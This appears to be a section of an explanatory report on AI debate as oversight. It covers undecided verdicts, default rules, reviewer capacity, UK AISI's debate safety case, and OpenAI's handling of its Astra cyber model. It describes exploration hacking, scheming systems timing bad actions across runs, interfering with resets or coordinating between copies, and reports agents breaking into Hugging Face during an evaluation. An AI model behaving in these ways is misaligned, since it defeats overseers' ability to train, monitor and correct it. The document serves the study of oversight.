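Setting a separate threshold for each group of questions can keep errors within a set limit, but it makes models abstain more often. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single threshold meant to keep errors within a limit. When the mix of questions shifted, errors exceeded the limit in up to 47 per cent of trials. With separate thresholds for different topics and levels of difficulty,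 two of the three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials on one set of science questions, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set, one of the two abstained from every question. A developer who demands high accuracy on high-stakes debates may likewise end up with a judge that decides few or none of them.

These studies grouped cases by features such as background or topic, not by stakes. High-stakes debates will be affected in the same way only if the judge finds them harder, as pessimists about uncheckable arguments expect. Their rarity may also make abstention more likely, since *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a confidence threshold causes abstention most often in the smallest subgroups.

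### Silence and visible doubt

Critics can object that abstention gives no verdict on the 30 actions for which people most wanted oversight. Defenders can reply that an undecided verdict is at least visible. A developer can list the 30 actions, look for what they have in common and improve the method. If the judge had guessed, the record would show 50 verdicts, with nothing to distinguish the guesses from the rest.

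This reply holds only if people use the list sensibly. Suppose 15 of the 30 actions would do harm and nobody in the debates can tell which.

| What happens to the 30 actions | Harmful actions that go ahead | Good actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The judge guesses | 7.5 on average | 7.5 on average |
| Undecided, and all go ahead | 15 | 0 |
| Undecided, and all stop | 0 | 15 |
| Undecided, and people who are right 80% of the time decide | 3 on average | 3 on average |

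Permitting every action on which the judge is undecided lets through twice as many harmful actions as deciding those cases by coin toss. Abstention therefore makes high-stakes decisions safer only if there is a default rule for undecided cases and people follow it even when they are busy or the proposed action looks attractive.

Leaving the choice to whoever is present is also a default rule, and it can be a poor one. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) models a system that withholds its prediction when it is unsure, leaving a person to decide unaided. It calls deferring to people "far from a neutral fix", because the uncertain cases are concentrated in groups the system already serves badly. In debate, the person would receive the 30 hardest questions, with transcripts that carry almost no information about who is right.

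### Blocking the action

The simplest default is to block every action whose debate ends undecided. If a harmful action would do *h* times as much harm as a good one would do good, blocking does better on average whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1/(1 + *h*). When *h* is 99, that threshold is 1 per cent. This is Chow's rule again, applied to the action instead of the verdict, and it favours blocking most actions that could do severe and irreversible damage.

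Blocking an action when debate is undecided can also cause harm. If the proposed action is a repair to a hospital's computer network, blocking it leaves the network open to attack. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-6 Astra, a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws. The company acknowledged that restricting these abilities would also prevent some legitimate work to fix vulnerabilities, at a time when AI-assisted attacks are increasing (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Developers therefore have to decide in advance, for each type of action, whether wrongly allowing it or wrongly blocking it would do less harm.

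The right default also depends on whether anyone is available to take over. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a monitor pauses tasks in which the model may be exceeding its authority. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues. When a program calls the model with no such review step, the task stops. The monitor uses classifiers rather than debate, but an undecided verdict could trigger the same two responses.

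### Passing the question to people

An expert can sometimes settle a question that a debate cannot. A doctor whose diagnosis rests on years of experience could not persuade a lay judge in 200 steps, but she doesn't have to if the developer asks her directly. This works for questions on which experts have a good record. It is much less promising when neither debater can find the flaw in an argument and the expert has only an afternoon to look, or when the question is beyond human experts too. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for questions of that second kind.

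Reviewers also have limited time. Suppose each high-stakes review takes two hours and five reviewers work eight-hour days. They can handle 20 cases a day, but 30 arrive, so after 20 working days 200 cases are waiting and a new one waits ten days. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the general point that the downside of referring a case to an expert depends on how busy the experts already are. A developer who estimated that downside from a quiet week would refer too many cases in a busy one.

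The reviewers could prevent this backlog by spending 80 minutes on each case from the start instead of two hours. The records would then show no delay, and the loss of care might go unnoticed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to supervising AI programmers, observes that human review capacity does not grow just because AI systems can produce more code. It argues that when the consequences of missing a defect feel remote, shallow review becomes rational even for someone who intends to be careful. For work like that of UK AISI's research assistant, even two hours per case is optimistic. UK AISI expects one 12-hour run to replace one or two weeks of human labour, so repeating 30 such runs by hand would take 30 to 60 working weeks.

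*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk. When demand exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. In the example, the developer would have to add three reviewers or cut the flow of undecided high-stakes cases by a third. Automatic rules can handle the 38 undecided routine cases if their effects are easy to reverse. The framework also recommends planting known errors in the queue to test whether reviewers catch them. If they catch 60 per cent of the planted errors, the developer should expect about 6 of the 15 harmful actions to get through.

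### More debate, an experiment or a proof

A developer could allow more rounds or use a stronger judge. Extra rounds help when a debater still has something useful to say, but for an argument like the one for F the judge would have to check nearly all of the 1,024 claims. Repeating the debate until it produces a verdict is worse than stopping. If a harmful action has a 10 per cent chance of approval in each debate, and developers hold up to five independent debates and accept the first approval, the chance that it gets through is about 41 per cent. Developers should therefore decide beforehand how many debates to hold and how undecided ones will count.

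Asking a narrower question is often a better use of the money. The judge may be unable to settle whether a new control program for the power station is safe, but able to settle whether it can open two particular valves at once. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* supports this idea. It had two models look for the source of their disagreement, and judges gained as much as 27.5 percentage points over debate in some conditions. The paper attributes the gains to reducing disagreements to simpler points that a judge could check. But settling a narrow question does not settle the broad one. If a developer debates only the valves and then approves the whole program, the verdict appears to cover parts of the program that the judge never checked.

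Some questions are better settled by testing. The developer could run the program on a replica of the power station, using past data, and see whether anything fails. This takes time and equipment, and it reveals only the failures that the test happens to trigger. Some actions, such as making a public announcement, cannot be tested realistically because the only way to learn their effects is to carry them out. A formal proof can rule out every case in which both valves open, including cases nobody thought to test, but it relies on a written description of the station. If the description leaves out a valve, the station may be unsafe even though the proof is correct.

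### Allowing the action within limits

If an action is too risky to approve and too valuable to block, the developer may be able to try it on a smaller scale. An update meant for 100,000 customers could go to 1,000 of them for a week, with a way to undo it. That makes the worst possible damage roughly a hundred times smaller, and the trial may supply the evidence the debate lacked. OpenAI did something similar when it restricted Astra's advanced security work to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow.

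Limits work only if the harm appears during the trial and the developer can reverse it. A flaw that causes trouble only after a year will pass a one-week test, and so will an AI system that behaves well only while the limits apply. Small approvals can also add up. Twenty trials of 1,000 customers expose as many people as one trial of 20,000, but nobody may have debated the larger step. The limits therefore have to cover the total as well as each action, because Christiano's warning about a thousand tiny steps applies here too.

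### Doubt as a veto

The choice of default determines which debater gains from confusion once the system is in use. If undecided actions go ahead, a proposer can get a harmful action through by defending it with an argument that nobody can check. If undecided actions are stopped, a critic can block a good action by making the judge doubt it. Suppose the judge settled 20 of 50 high-stakes debates, and in 16 of those it approved a good action. If the critic learns to create enough doubt to stop 12 of the 16, the judge settles only 8 of the 50, but the overall undecided rate rises only from 6.8 to 8 per cent, which a developer might easily overlook.

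Prover-estimator debate gives the critic some of this power by design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the estimator can defeat a correct but delicate argument by assigning low probabilities to many of its subclaims. They compare the proposer's remedy to good practice in code review. A reviewer who suspects a bug but cannot find it asks for more tests, and the programmer supplies enough of them that the code still looks sound even if any one test is unreliable. But writing tests takes time, and in a debate about an urgent repair, a hostile critic may succeed just by causing that delay.

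Developers can check whether a critic is abusing undecided verdicts by planting good actions they already know are safe and counting how many it leaves undecided. They can also have people review a random sample of the blocked actions. Neither check will find a critic that raises unfounded doubts in only a few important cases, because one blocked repair will not stand out among hundreds of ordinary refusals. This is a good reason to have people review the most valuable blocked actions even when the queue is long.

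### A safety case that depends on low stakes

The most detailed plan for relying on debate in practice is the safety case sketch that Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving wrote for UK AISI in May 2025. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can use a system safely for a particular purpose. This one covers two copies of an AI research assistant. One answers developers' questions but cannot run code. The other works in the sealed datacentre and sends back something like a research paper. To defend the case, a developer would have to establish four claims:

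1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
4. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The first claim is difficult because a model might avoid trying a strategy, such as making a good counterargument it doesn't want people to see, so that training never reinforces it. UK AISI calls this exploration hacking, and the case needs evidence that it has not happened. One idea is to compare the model's rewards with the best of many attempts by a model that the developers trust, but Buhl and colleagues say they do not know how to get a robust guarantee and call this a major gap. The second claim needs questions with stable arguments, human judges without large systematic errors, and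 a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues were relying on prover-estimator debate, which had not yet been published and whose proof later needed correcting.

Developers regularly retrain the system on the debates it holds while in use, and they train a separate "checker" version of the model to debate each finished paper. They use a paper only if every debate favours it, so an undecided debate would block the paper. An undecided debate about an action inside the datacentre apparently would not stop the action, and the institute relies on the sealed building to limit the damage.

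Requiring several favourable verdicts is a very effective way to screen out false papers if the debates fail independently. A false paper with a 10 per cent chance of passing each debate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing three. A true paper with a 90 per cent chance of passing each has a 73 per cent chance of passing three, but only a 35 per cent chance of passing ten. But if the judge has a consistent weakness, a false paper that exploits it will pass ten debates almost as easily as one.

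The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions it would take to do serious damage. Suppose the assistant takes 1,000 actions in a run, an average of 10 are bad, and it would need 30 bad ones to pass off a false result. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of 30 or more in a run is less than one in a million. But a scheming system could take 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others, and still average 10 per run. UK AISI relies on resetting the datacentre to stop separate runs from coordinating, but accepts that the system might interfere with the reset, or that copies of it might coordinate without communicating.

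If a single bad action could cause a disaster, no realistic error rate would be low enough, so the fourth claim fails by definition in a high-stakes setting. The third fails too, because retraining would come too late to prevent the damage, and the developer would need another guarantee that the system will behave in use as it did in training. Buhl and colleagues expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not qualify as low-stakes. They still see value in the safety case because early systems working under careful conditions might qualify, and could do research that makes later ones safer.

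Buhl and colleagues suggest two ways to extend the argument to high-stakes questions. First, the system could generate many possible actions and apply something like continued training to them before taking any, which would reduce the expected damage but not remove the risk. Undecided verdicts might matter less with this approach, since the system could choose an action whose debate had a clear result, although that would favour actions that are easy to defend. Second, they hope that methods for detecting exploration hacking would also show how the system behaves in unusual situations. They are "far from confident" in either idea and say that nobody could make a strong argument of this kind with present techniques.

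The protocol returns no answer when a question has no stable argument, and Buhl and colleagues accept that it will not be very useful if this happens for a large share of relevant questions. They say that research taste and research plans, both of which an AI researcher would need, may be hard to defend by step-by-step argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly for departing from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and for paying too little attention to managing hazards throughout a system's life. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues does include continued training, but a developer following it would still have to write instructions for what to do if half of the assistant's papers come back undecided.

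### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Companies have occasionally treated an unsettled question as if the dangerous answer were true. In August 2026, OpenAI did this with the question of whether Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the level of hacking ability that the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, calls Critical. This was a capability evaluation and involved no debate between AI systems.

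A model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra is at this level, based on expert assessments and internal tests over the previous few days. Testing was still under way, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the company had not yet classified Astra as Critical.

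OpenAI acted before the model was classified. It moved work on higher-capability models into isolated environments with restricted network access and strengthened the protection of the model's weights, the numbers that define it. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new standards. Monitors began reading the model's reasoning whenever it acted on its own, including in training, and could trigger a review that interrupted the work. The company also said it would ask government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test the model. Its framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, regardless of release plans, so OpenAI was acting on the possibility that this requirement already applied.

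The company separately paused some training for two weeks, for mixed reasons. In July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation that did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both that incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra as reasons for urgency.

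On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the threshold. The model had a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI released Astra two days after the announcement, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

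The episode shows that a company can follow a default rule when doing so is costly, and that a temporary restriction can give it time to find the answer. But OpenAI judged its own model and designed its own controls, so outsiders have to trust its account of much of this. It also had only one question to settle, and could spend 25 days and its security staff's attention on it. A developer with 30 undecided high-stakes actions a day could not investigate each of them this way. Astra also turned out to have the dangerous ability, which more testing could demonstrate. Further testing might never settle a debate over an obfuscated argument, so a developer who blocked the action while looking for more evidence could be blocking it permanently.
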